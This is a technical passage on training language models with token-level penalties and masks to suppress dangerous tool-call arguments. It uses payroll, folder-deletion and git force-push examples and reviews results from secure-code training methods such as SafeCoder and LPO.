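There is good evidence that penalties alone can improve a model. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, had models attempt 7,500 maths problems, discarded the correct attempts and trained only against the wrong ones. This raised the share of test problems that a Qwen maths model solved at the first attempt from 63.2 to 75.7 per cent. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that also used the correct attempts, reached 76.6 and 76.3 per cent.

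The penalty also preserved variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model and the model trained on penalties each found at least one right answer for 96.9 per cent of the problems, compared with 91.2 per cent for a model trained only on its correct attempts. A model trained with the full penalty but a tenth of the usual weight on correct attempts scored 76.6 per cent with one attempt per problem and 96.7 per cent with 256.

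Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same gradient that produces squeezing. They regard it as a strength that the removed probability moves to outputs the model already gave a reasonable probability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, call the same redistribution blind, because it raises the probability of the dominant token and doesn't restore that of a valid token that earlier training had suppressed.

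I think both are right about their own cases, and the difference lies in what the model believed beforehand.

The Qwen model could already solve nearly all the test problems within 256 attempts, so a correct continuation was usually among its likely alternatives. Zhu and colleagues recommend the approach for models with strong prior knowledge. They also penalised the model's own attempts, which rarely contain very improbable tokens, and their loss pushes only weakly against such tokens.

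For a tool call, the model's ranking helps if the safe argument is the most likely alternative to the bad one, not just a plausible one. With `ana` at 0.97 and `all` at 0.001, whatever `all` loses goes to `ana`. But if `everyone` is at 0.30 and `ana` at 0.15, most of it goes to `everyone`, which is also wrong. A developer can check this before training by looking at the model's top few tokens at the relevant prefix.

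In a similar measurement on 1,000 maths problems, Wang and colleagues gave the Qwen maths model the correct solution so far. The model ranked the next correct token first in 83.8 per cent of cases and among its top eight in 97.5 per cent. At about one position in seven, the correct token was in the top eight but not first. When an attempt is wrong, their method adds a pull towards the reference model's top eight tokens, excluding the penalised one. They report gains of up to 6 per cent at the first attempt over training with the standard restraint that keeps the model close to the reference model. In the payroll example, the top eight would include `everyone`, which would get more of the pull than `ana` because the pull is proportional to current probability.

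*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tracked the top candidates during training and found that penalties alone slowed the concentration of probability on the first-ranked token but didn't stop it. Its method therefore strengthens the penalty only when the wrong token is ranked first, because pushing it down can then flatten the distribution. It also spreads the reward for correct attempts over several top candidates. With both changes, the Qwen maths model's average over six benchmarks rose by 17.6 per cent at one attempt and 4.1 per cent at 256 attempts.

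### Adding the safe token

If the developer knows the right recipient, they don't need to rely on the model's ranking. Ordinary likelihood training on `ana` at the same prefix also pushes `everyone` down. If the negated log-likelihood on `all` is added at equal weight, its upward push on `everyone` exactly cancels this downward push, so the logit of `everyone` stays the same while `ana` rises and `all` falls. With the unlikelihood loss at equal weight instead, the two pushes cancel when the probability of `all` is 0.50, and the downward push is larger once it falls below that.

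The table gives the probabilities when `all` reaches 0.01, again assuming that training changes only the logits at this prefix. Any penalty in the last three rows is the negated log-likelihood.

| Training | `everyone` | `ana` | File goes to whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (`all` at 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Penalty on `all`, proportional sharing | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Penalty on `all`, following the gradients | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
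| Penalty on `all` and likelihood on `ana` | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood on `ana` only | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The last row looks best but takes more than ten times as many steps as the row above it. After the same number of steps as the combined training, likelihood on `ana` alone would still leave about a 0.31 chance that the file goes to the whole company. The penalty speeds up training, while the likelihood term determines where the removed probability goes.

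### When the good token falls as well

The good token always gains probability in this calculation, but in real models it often loses probability, even though training raises it relative to the bad token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They produced it with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

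This happens because a model can't change its logits independently. It computes each one by multiplying a list of numbers that represents the prefix with a list that represents the token, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Training on a pair moves the prefix's list in the direction of the good token's list minus the bad token's. Suppose the good token "No" is (3, 1), the bad token "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 2), where the numbers are invented and the first represents whether a word is negative. "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), because the 3 they share cancels out. Adding (0, 1) to the prefix's list raises the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2, and leaves "Never" unchanged. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" rises more than either.

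The consequences can be serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Adding a likelihood term on the good answer helps, because its gradient grows as that answer becomes less likely. A loss based only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods can keep falling while both become less likely. In their experiments, though, adding the term worked less well than removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations in the model.

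That filter is a poor fit for tool calls. A right and a wrong call that differ only in the recipient are bound to look alike, and such pairs also isolate the mistake, so the filter would probably discard the most useful data. Ren and Sutherland note that the upward push on the good answer offsets the side effects of the penalty when both act after the same prefix. In the payroll pair, that holds for `ana` and `all`, the first tokens that differ. But `-staff` comes after `all` and has no counterpart in the good call, so a penalty there would favour the next most likely ending, such as `-hands`.

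Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, finds a related problem in GRPO, where some tokens in a wrong answer should not be penalised at all.

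## Choosing which tokens to penalise

The wrong payroll call is around thirty tokens long, and most of them also belong in the correct call. A developer who wants to penalise the mistake must choose which of them to penalise. From widest to narrowest, the options are the whole call, the whole value of the dangerous argument, only the tokens that differ from the correct call, or only the *divergence token*, which is the first token that differs.

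Suppose the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) cuts `all-staff` into `all`, `-` and `staff`, cuts paths before each slash, and keeps the closing `"}}` together as one token. The four masks then cover these tokens of the three bad calls:

| Mask | Payroll file | Folder | Git push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole call | all tokens | all tokens | all tokens |
| Argument value | `all`, `-`, `staff` | `/home`, `/ana`, `/project` | `git`, `push`, `--`, `force`, `origin`, `main` |
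| Difference | `all`, `-`, `staff` | none | `--`, `force` |
| Divergence token | `all` | `"}}` | `--` |

In the folder example, the value mask penalises three tokens that are also in the right path, and it leaves out the closing quotation mark that makes the call dangerous. The difference mask is empty because every token in the wrong call also appears in the right one.

### The whole call

A whole-call mask is the easiest to build, since it needs neither a JSON parser nor a good call for comparison. Under the unlikelihood loss it also does the most harm. Up to the divergence token, the good and bad calls are the same text after the same prefix, so one probability *p* enters both the ordinary loss on the good call and the penalty on the bad one. If the penalty has weight λ, the combined loss on such a token is

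$$-\log p - \lambda \log(1-p)$$

The loss on a shared token is lowest at *p* = 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty weight (derived for this report, not taken from a paper). With λ at 1, training pushes the probability of every shared token towards 0.5. With λ at 0.3, the target is 0.77, and the model would write a run of twenty shared tokens correctly only about once in 190 attempts. Ordinary training on other good calls would soften this effect, but the penalty would still lower the probability of the tool's name and the JSON format.

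The negated log-likelihood works better on shared tokens because, at equal weight, it exactly cancels the ordinary loss. Kovalenko and Redchych can apply DPO to whole turns for the same reason, since the part before the divergence drops out of the comparison. The cancellation ends at the divergence token because the two calls have different prefixes from there on.

*Large Language Models for Code* (2023) compared masks of different widths on 803 pairs of programs, each pair showing the code before and after a security fix. Marking every token as changed gave the weakest control over security, though the paper used a contrastive loss rather than unlikelihood. Some of that weakness may come from losing a separate loss term, which kept the model close to the original on unchanged code and so had no effect when every token was marked as changed.

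Reinforcement learning often applies a whole-call mask by default, because it penalises every token of a failed attempt. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measured the effect in agents that use tools to solve maths problems. In 468 of 500 training batches, correct attempts contained fewer tool-call tokens per turn than wrong ones. The total credit on complete tool calls, including their opening and closing markers, was negative in 404 batches. On balance, training discouraged tool calls in general, whether or not the individual calls were at fault.

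### The argument value and the difference

A difference mask requires both a bad call and a corrected version of it. A value mask requires only the bad call and the name of the dangerous argument, so it is the natural choice when a developer has logs of harmful calls but no corrected versions.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) builds token masks for insecure code. It tokenises the secure and insecure versions of a program and compares them with difflib, a standard Python library that finds the stretches two sequences share. The mask covers the tokens outside those stretches. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) also marks the tokens that differ. Comparing tokens rather than characters avoids some odd matches, such as the two a's shared by `ana` and `all-staff`.

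Kovalenko and Redchych instead use one unbroken *suppression span*, meaning the tokens of the bad continuation to which the negative loss applies. It starts at the divergence token and stops just before the longest ending that the two turns share. On the payroll pair it gives `all`, `-` and `staff`, the same as difflib. The results differ if the bad call has both the wrong file and the wrong recipient, because the unbroken span also covers the harmless text between the two values, including the argument name `to`.

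When *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* used a narrow mask, training models only on the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs, the models began to write code that was incoherent or didn't parse, which a security analyser can misclassify as secure. The remedy was to add ordinary likelihood training on the remaining tokens of the secure program. Tests of tool agents can have the same loophole, since a call with broken JSON doesn't send the payroll file and would look safe in a test that counted only misdirected files.

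### Matching JSON fields to tokens

The loss is computed on tokens, but a JSON parser works with fields and characters, so the developer has to map the argument's value to tokens. The developer first renders the whole conversation, including the bad call, into the exact string the model will read, then tokenises that string once, recording where each token starts and ends. The developer then finds the value's characters within the call and marks every token that overlaps them.

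The search for the value has to match the text as it is encoded in the JSON, where é may appear as `\u00e9`. It has to cover only the tool call, because the user's message may contain the same path. A token can also straddle the edge of the value. Some vocabularies have a single token for a quotation mark followed by a slash, and marking it penalises the start of every absolute path.

Tokenising the prefix and the value separately and then joining the two lists gives the wrong tokens wherever the tokeniser would have merged characters across the join. The penalty then falls on a token sequence that the model would hardly ever generate, while the sequence it does generate goes unpenalised.

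Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes a similar error in reinforcement learning. The training program turns the model's tokens into text to find the tool call, and later turns the text back into tokens to compute the loss. The new tokens can differ from the originals. For example, the model may have written "hello" as two tokens, `he` and `llo`, where the tokeniser produces one. Rewriting the parsed JSON can also change the spacing or the order of the arguments, or turn `false` into `False`. The training program usually doesn't crash, but the loss and its mask now apply to tokens the model never produced.

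The guide recommends keeping the model's original tokens and never re-encoding them. The program builds the mask as the conversation grows, while it is still clear which tokens came from the model and which from a tool. This works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier text unchanged. Hugging Face checked the templates of 19 model families and found that 18 meet this condition. The exception, Qwen3, drops an empty reasoning block when a tool result follows, and a one-line change fixes it.

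When a developer writes a pair of calls as text, there are no original tokens to keep, but both calls should still go through the same JSON writer. Otherwise, if the bad call lists `to` before `file`, the calls first differ at an argument name, and a divergence mask penalises `to` instead of `all`.

The simplest check is to convert the marked tokens back into text and read them. Automatic checks also help. *SkillGate* (2026) trains agents that open files of stored instructions, using two masks. One excludes the file-opening calls entirely, and the other covers only the tokens that name the chosen instructions. The code checks at three points that the masks don't overlap, and stops training if they do.

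### A six-token address

When a bad value spans several tokens, the unlikelihood loss can act almost entirely on the wrong ones. The calculation below was derived for this report from the loss formulas, not measured in an experiment.

Suppose the bad recipient is `all-staff@acme.com`, which the tokeniser splits into `all`, `-`, `staff`, `@`, `acme` and `.com`. The model seldom starts this address, so `all` has a probability of 0.001. Once it has written `all`, the rest is nearly automatic, and each of the other five tokens has a probability of 0.95 given what precedes it. A value mask covers all six:

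| Token | *p* | Unlikelihood loss | Unlikelihood push | Negated log-likelihood push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `all` | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Each later token | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Share falling on `all` | | 0.007% | 0.02% | 80% |

After 100 training steps under the earlier simplification, with the same step size of 0.1, the probability of each later token falls from 0.95 to about 0.16. The first token's probability falls only from 0.00100 to 0.00099.

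The training cuts the probability of the complete address from about 8 in 10,000 to 1 in 11 million, but in a million calls the model would still begin the address about 990 times, down from 1,000. It has learned to garble the address after starting it, so the file might go to `all-hands@acme.com` or to an address at another company's domain. A developer who tracks only the probability of the complete address would miss this and conclude that the training had worked. The penalty on `.com` after `acme` may also make the model less likely to complete `ana@acme.com`, which needs the same ending.

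If the good recipient is `ana@acme.com`, a difference mask protects Ana's address by removing the shared ending, leaving `all`, `-` and `staff`. But `-` and `staff` still have a combined loss of about 6.0, compared with 0.001 for `all`.

Penalising only the divergence token applies the whole penalty to `all`, but the push is still only 0.001. The narrow mask prevents the garbling but doesn't strengthen the penalty. A stronger push has to come from another source, such as likelihood training on `ana` at the same prefix.

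The choice of mask matters less for the negated log-likelihood, which puts 80 per cent of its push on `all` even with the wide mask. NPO divides its push among the tokens in the same proportions, because it acts on the log-probability of the whole span. One could also apply unlikelihood to the complete address as a single event, which has a probability of 0.00077. This divides the push in the same way, but the push on `all` is only about 0.0008.

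### Harm without a harmful token

In the folder example, the dangerous token is `"}}`, which nearly every valid call needs. Hugging Face's sample call also has the closing quotation mark and braces as one token, so training can't penalise the quotation mark alone. Applied literally to the folder example, Kovalenko and Redchych's rule gives an empty suppression span, because the token where the two calls diverge also begins the ending they share. They make one exception, for a turn that stops before a call it should have made, and there they penalise only the marker that ends the turn. The folder call stops too early inside an argument, so it would need a separate exception.

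A divergence mask finds the token to penalise, which here is the `"}}` after `/home/ana/project`. The penalty lowers that token's probability, and so does likelihood training on `/build` at the same prefix. The model may then become less likely to close calls in general, as happened when an early version of Kovalenko and Redchych's training penalised closing tags. The training data therefore needs many correct calls that end right after a path, including some where the user wants the whole project deleted.

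A missing flag is harder still to penalise. Suppose Ana asks to see what a push would upload without uploading anything. The right command is `git push --dry-run origin main`, and the wrong one is `git push origin main`. Every token in the wrong command also appears in the right one, so the difference mask is empty. The divergence mask marks `origin`, the first token where the wrong command departs from the right one. But in the earlier example, where the bad command was `git push --force origin main`, `origin` was the good token after `git push` and `--` was the bad one. The two pairs therefore train the model towards opposite choices after `git push`, and only the user's request distinguishes the two cases.

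When a security fix only adds code, a character-level comparison marks nothing in the unsafe version, so its mask is all zeros. *Large Language Models for Code* instead marks changed characters in the safe program and whole changed lines in the unsafe one, which worked better than using either kind of mask for both. This doesn't transfer well to tool calls, because a call is often a single line of JSON, and marking the line marks the whole call. For a missing flag such as `--dry-run`, likelihood training on the flag seems better. Through the softmax, raising the flag's probability also lowers the probability of `origin`, the token that the unsafe call has in its place. This works without having to choose a token to penalise.

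In the force-push example, the divergence token, `--`, also begins `--dry-run`, so penalising it discourages the safe preview along with the dangerous push. The second token, `force`, is a better target, although it also appears in `--force-with-lease`, a safer option that won't overwrite changes the user hasn't seen.

The token to penalise is the one that commits the model to harm, which may not be the first token that differs from a safe call. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that takes an answer and estimates, after each token, how likely the model is to finish correctly from there. In its example, a maths problem, each estimate came from 529 sampled completions. Tokens where the success rate jumps are pivotal, and the search builds preference pairs around them. Low probability alone did not identify these tokens. The same search could measure the chance of a harmful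 call in a sandbox, and that chance should jump at `force` if the model often continues safely after `--`. This would take a lot of compute, and when mistakes are rare, the samples from most positions would contain no harmful calls.

A mask that penalises one spelling of a dangerous command misses equivalent spellings that use different tokens. The commands `rm -rf build`, `rm -r -f build` and `rm --recursive --force build` all delete a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation, but they share few tokens. A penalty on `rf` doesn't penalise the other two spellings, and some of the removed probability will go to them. Adding up the probabilities of several bad tokens, as Zhang's version of the loss does, only works when the tokens are alternatives at the same position. Here the alternatives after `rm` are `-` and `--`, which also begin harmless options. The developer therefore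 has to supply a bad call for each spelling, perhaps with a program that rewrites commands into equivalent forms.

### Choosing tokens without labels

The difference and divergence masks need a good call for comparison, and the value mask needs someone to say which argument is dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a failed run often comes with nothing but a low score. Several methods then pick tokens by the model's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

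$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, rank the tokens of each failed run by entropy and penalise only a chosen share, starting with the most uncertain. They keep all the tokens of successful runs. To test whether uncertainty indicates mistakes, they examined failed command-line tasks in which the stretches of text that caused the failure had been marked. Of the marked stretches, 72 per cent were above the 80th percentile of entropy within their run, compared with 20 per cent of random stretches of the same length.

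They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems with a Python tool:

| Share of tokens penalised in failed runs | Best average score | Tool calls per run, steps 601–700 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4 | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 13.1 | 0.00 |

Exempting the most certain tenth of tokens from the penalty helped a little. However, the scores are from each run's best checkpoint, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are, and on maths without tools a similar lead had disappeared by the last checkpoint (37.0 against 37.1). In the third row, where only a fifth of the tokens were penalised, the model practically stopped using the tool, so penalising fewer tokens does not automatically protect tool use. Perhaps failed runs that skip the tool consist mostly of confident text, which the filter exempts.

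Other measurements of entropy support the idea only in part. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that about a quarter of tokens have high entropy and that these are more common in failed runs, while low-entropy tokens look almost the same in successful and failed runs. But *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that high-entropy tokens are often function words or formatting characters. Hu and colleagues found their high-entropy tokens mostly in reasoning text, not in formatting. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. The rise probably reflects new information, whether or not the agent is about to make a mistake.

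Entropy has a more basic defect for dangerous arguments, which is that it falls as the model becomes more certain of the wrong token. When the model gave `all` a probability of 0.50, `everyone` 0.30 and `ana` 0.15, those three tokens alone contributed about 1 nat of entropy, and a filter might well select that position. If the model gives `all` a probability of 0.99, the entropy can be as low as 0.06 nats. The filter would then probably skip the mistake the model is most likely to make, which is also the one where the unlikelihood loss works best.

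Researchers disagree about whether to reduce the penalty when the model is choosing between tokens of similar probability. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the gap between the two most probable tokens, and in failed attempts it assigns a smaller share of the penalty where that gap is small. At the prefix with `all` at 0.50 and `everyone` at 0.30, it would weaken the penalty, whereas an entropy filter would keep it. An earlier method that Hu and colleagues use for comparison does not penalise high-probability tokens in failed runs. On the six-token address, this method correctly penalises `all` and not the five later tokens, but it also leaves `all` unpenalised when its probability is 0.99.

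*Selective credit masking* is more cautious, because it withholds rewards instead of choosing where to add penalties. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides long tool-use tasks into smaller ones and checks each separately. Even when a smaller task succeeds, simple programs flag turns that contain malformed calls, break the rules of the tool interface or repeat actions without progress. All tokens in a flagged turn lose any positive credit but keep negative credit.

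On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.0 before reinforcement learning and 67.6 after it. When every turn received credit for the whole run, the score was 63.2. Both versions used the same masking, so the gain comes from checking the small tasks separately, and the effect of the mask is unknown.

*TACO* (2026) also multiplies each token's credit by zero or one, which can remove a reward or penalty but never reverse it. This removes the reward for a correct but unnecessary tool call, and the penalty on sound reasoning that comes before a tool call that misleads the agent.

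In the payroll file example, such a rule would stop training from rewarding `all-staff` in a run that otherwise succeeded. It wouldn't make the address less likely, so it is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of zero-loss masking. The mask would also need to cover the whole address. If the developer withheld credit from `all` alone, a successful run would still reward `-` and `staff` for completing the address.

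Hu and colleagues saw a related failure when they dropped individual tokens whose probabilities had changed too much since the model generated them. Training collapsed after about 1,200 updates, but it stayed stable when they dropped whole runs by the same measure. They point out that a dropped token remains in the prefix of every later token.

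## Results on insecure code and toxic text

Most experiments with masked penalties concern program code, where one wrong value can make an otherwise correct program unsafe. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* introduced an early method of this kind in 2024 under the name SafeCoder. Its illustration comes close to a dangerous argument. A user asks for a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, and the insecure and secure answers differ in one value:

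```
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

Both lines run and return a key, but the recommended minimum is 2048 bits. As with the payroll file, either version would pass a format check.

### SafeCoder

SafeCoder's masks cover only the tokens that differ, here `1024` and `2048`. In its training data, which comes from security fixes that programmers published on GitHub, such tokens make up about 9 per cent of a program on average. Let $x$ be the request, $y^+$ the secure program with mask $m^+$, and $y^-$ the insecure program with mask $m^-$. The loss for a pair is

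$$L = -\sum_t m^+_t \log p(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t m^-_t \log\bigl(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first sum is ordinary likelihood training on the secure tokens, and the second is the unlikelihood loss on the insecure ones. At the RSA prefix, the first raises the probability of `2048` and the second lowers the probability of `1024`. This is the combination that worked in the payroll calculation.

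The training data had 1,268 pairs covering 25 types of weakness in six programming languages. To preserve the model's other abilities, SafeCoder mixed them with five to twelve times as many ordinary instructions and answers, trained with the ordinary loss. Each model was then tested by writing 100 programs for each of 60 tasks, which CodeQL checked for known flaws without running the code. Across six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, 59 to 70 per cent of programs were secure after ordinary instruction tuning alone, and 89 to 93 per cent were secure after SafeCoder. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt fell by about one to three percentage points.

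The paper then removed one component at a time. The figures are percentages of secure programs:

| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9 | 69.9 |
| SafeCoder without the new pairs | 74.1 | 69.2 |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| SafeCoder without unlikelihood | 87.0 | 79.0 |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1 | 90.9 |

The model trained without unlikelihood is the fair baseline for measuring the penalty's effect, because it still learned from the secure tokens. It achieved 24 of the 29 points that the full method gained over ordinary tuning on StarCoder-1B, and 9 of 21 on Phi-2. The penalty therefore added about 5 points on StarCoder-1B and 12 on Phi-2. Comparing the full method only with ordinary tuning would overstate the penalty's effect, especially on StarCoder-1B.

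Without masks, both losses apply to every token. At equal weights, this should pull the probability of each token in the programs' shared opening towards 0.5 and so damage ordinary code. But HumanEval scores were slightly higher without masks than with them, at 20.1 against 19.4 per cent for StarCoder-1B and 47.1 against 46.1 per cent for Phi-2. The much larger supply of ordinary examples probably repaired most of the damage. The security test could also miss some of it, because the test discards programs that don't parse.

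Removing data did more harm than removing either the masks or the penalty. The model in the second row was trained on only 803 older pairs, which cover nine types of weakness. On Phi-2, this training produced code no more secure than ordinary tuning did. A developer with limited time may gain more from writing new kinds of bad calls than from refining the loss.

### Localized preference optimisation

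SafeCoder raises good tokens and lowers bad ones in two separate terms. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) compares them in a single term instead, with a loss named *localized preference optimisation* (LPO). It first computes how far the secure tokens lead the insecure ones:

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log p(y^+_t) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log p(y^-_t)$$

Each probability depends on the request and the earlier tokens, as before. |*y*| is the number of tokens in the program, and β is a scale, set to 10. The preference loss is

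$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and γ, set to 5.4, is the lead the training aims for. The loss acts on log *p*, like the negated log-likelihood, so the push doesn't vanish when the insecure token is rare. It weakens only as the lead passes γ.

For long programs that can take a very long time. Suppose two 300-token programs differ in one token. With the published settings, the push drops to half its maximum only when the secure token is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as the insecure one. (This is a calculation from the formula, not a measurement.) Training can also widen the lead while both tokens become less likely, and the masked loss has no term that protects the rest of the program. This helps explain the incoherent code that resulted from the masked loss alone. The likelihood term that the paper added for the remaining tokens is

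$$-\alpha \sum_t (1 - m^+_t) \log p(y^+_t)$$

with α set to 0.05.

The table shows results for StarCoder2-7B. The flaw rate comes from SecurityEval, a set of security-sensitive programming prompts, and counts only programs that parse.

| Training | Programs with a flaw (%) | HumanEval problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood on secure programs only | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| LPO without masks | 32.0 | 38.3 |
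| LPO without the added likelihood term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |

Training against the insecure programs lowered the flaw rate by another 20 points when masks were used, but without masks it gave no improvement over training on the secure programs alone. One possible cause is that the loss is divided by program length. If the secure program is longer, the loss terms for the tokens in the shared opening no longer cancel out, and the unmasked loss slightly lowers the probability of those tokens.

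The model trained without the added likelihood term had the fewest flaws, but its share of problems solved was 11 points lower than the full method's. The added term didn't always prevent this loss. On Mistral-7B, full LPO cut flaws from 27.4 to 14.7 per cent compared with likelihood training alone, but the share of problems solved fell from 37.1 to 28.7 per cent. On one of the paper's four security tests, Phi-2 had more flaws after LPO than before.

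The quality of the good examples mattered as much as the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the 10,000 pairs, and security tools found flaws in 37 per cent of the programs it meant to be secure. One round of repairs reduced that to 13 per cent. Training on the unrepaired pairs left 30.7 per cent of the model's programs flawed, almost as many as likelihood training on repaired programs. A developer who automatically generates thousands of "correct" tool calls without checking that they are safe could have the same problem.

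### Programs that are secure but don't work

Both papers measured security on one set of tasks and correctness on another, so a model could score well on each and still fail to write programs that are secure and do what the user asked. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same programs for security and correctness. SafeCoder training reduced the share of programs that were both secure and correct on three of five models. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of correct programs fell from 91 to 64 per cent. The share of those correct programs that were also secure rose from 76 to 82 per cent, but the share of all programs that passed both checks fell from 70 to 53 per cent.

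*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeCoder with the same measures and found the opposite. The share passing both checks rose from 67 to 78 per cent for the same Qwen model and from 66 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where Huang and colleagues had found a fall from 69 to 58. Wang, Das and colleagues used SafeCoder's original data and default settings, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference. Their main test had only 17 tasks, so a change on one task can move the average by up to six points.

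In a third test, reported in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on SafeCoder's data. The model's score rose from 75.9 to 87.2 per cent on a benchmark that measures only security, but fell from 28.9 to 19.2 per cent on C and C++ tasks that require code to be both secure and correct.

I would trust SafeCoder's security gain more than the claim that it preserves other abilities, but even the security gain depends on which flaws are counted. The original test looked only for the flaw that each task was designed to provoke. When *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* counted every flaw its tools could find, the share of flawed programs on SecurityEval was only about four to seven percentage points lower for SafeCoder models than for models without SafeCoder training.

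### Rewards for single tokens

Quan and colleagues also used token-level training signals in reinforcement learning, in a method called SRCode. The model writes a program, and a stronger model marks the tokens that implement a security measure, such as a check on the length of an input. Each marked token earns a fixed reward. If the program contains flaws, SRCode divides a penalty based on their number and severity equally among all the program's tokens, so only the reward targets specific tokens. In a thirty-token payroll call, `all` would receive one thirtieth of the penalty, the same share as a brace.

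The parts of the method were tested on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the C and C++ tasks that require secure and correct code. Without further training, the model scored 28.9 per cent, and supervised training on finding and repairing flaws raised this to 32.7. When reinforcement learning followed the supervised training, using only a score for the whole program lowered the result to 30.8, while using token-level signals raised it to 38.5.

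This is good evidence for targeting rewards but little evidence about targeting penalties, since no version of the method did that. The reward is also less narrow than it looks, because the training algorithm passes part of each token's reward back to earlier tokens.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, use the model's own mistakes as negative examples. A language model first marks risky points in 1,353 secure C and C++ functions, such as where the programmer chose `strncpy`, which limits how much text it copies, over `strcpy`, which doesn't. At each point, the model in training writes its own continuation, and a loss similar to DPO favours the secure original over it. The updated model writes new continuations for the next round.

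For tool calls, this would help because supplied mistakes are guesses about which errors the model will make. If a model confuses two colleagues named Ana often enough, that mistake would appear in its own samples. However, the published algorithm treats every continuation as a bad example without checking it. A continuation identical to the original cancels out of the loss, but the algorithm would penalize a safe one with different wording.

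On SecurityEval, 75.8 per cent of the programs from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama passed the security check after this training, compared with 57.0 after likelihood training on secure code and 73.7 with SafeCoder. The benchmark has 121 prompts, so the lead over SafeCoder is two or three programs. In a version where the model still wrote its own bad examples, but not at marked risky points, 69.6 per cent of programs passed.

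### Weaknesses absent from training

A developer can't list every dangerous argument, so it matters whether training against some mistakes prevents others. SafeCoder gave no consistent gain on types of weakness missing from its training data. The share of secure programs fell from 61.4 to 57.4 per cent on StarCoder-1B and from 63.3 to 62.8 on Phi-2, but rose from 49.3 to 50.4 on CodeLlama-7B and from 57.7 to 67.4 on Mistral-7B.

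LPO did much better in a similar test. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* removed from its training data every type of weakness that appears in two of its test sets. After training on the remaining data, StarCoder2-7B wrote flawed programs 16.6 per cent of the time on SecurityEval, compared with 11.4 per cent after training on all the data and 56.3 per cent before training. The paper credits the breadth of its data, which covers 431 types of weakness, while SafeCoder's covers 25. Many types are closely related, so the model may have trained on some that resemble those removed. The test also didn't include a model trained only on secure programs with the same types removed, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the secure examples.

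Chen and colleagues did include that comparison. They trained on 110 types of weakness and tested on 40 others, with these numbers of flaws:

| Model | Untrained | Secure code only | Penalty on the model's own continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 32 |

The penalty worked better than training on secure code alone for every model. Compared with the untrained models, it improved CodeLlama by 47 per cent but the two Qwen models by only about 13 per cent. Flaws unexpectedly rose after training on secure code alone. That training also made the Qwen models much better at HumanEval, so they may have written more complete programs with more places for a flaw, which a count of flaws doesn't correct for.

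Wang, Das and colleagues also report gains on types of weakness absent from training. They train one copy of a model with LPO to prefer secure programs and another to prefer insecure ones. Then they add the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtract 1.5 times the second copy's. On twelve tasks with such weaknesses, the share of programs that were both secure and correct rose by 2.0 to 39.1 percentage points across six models.

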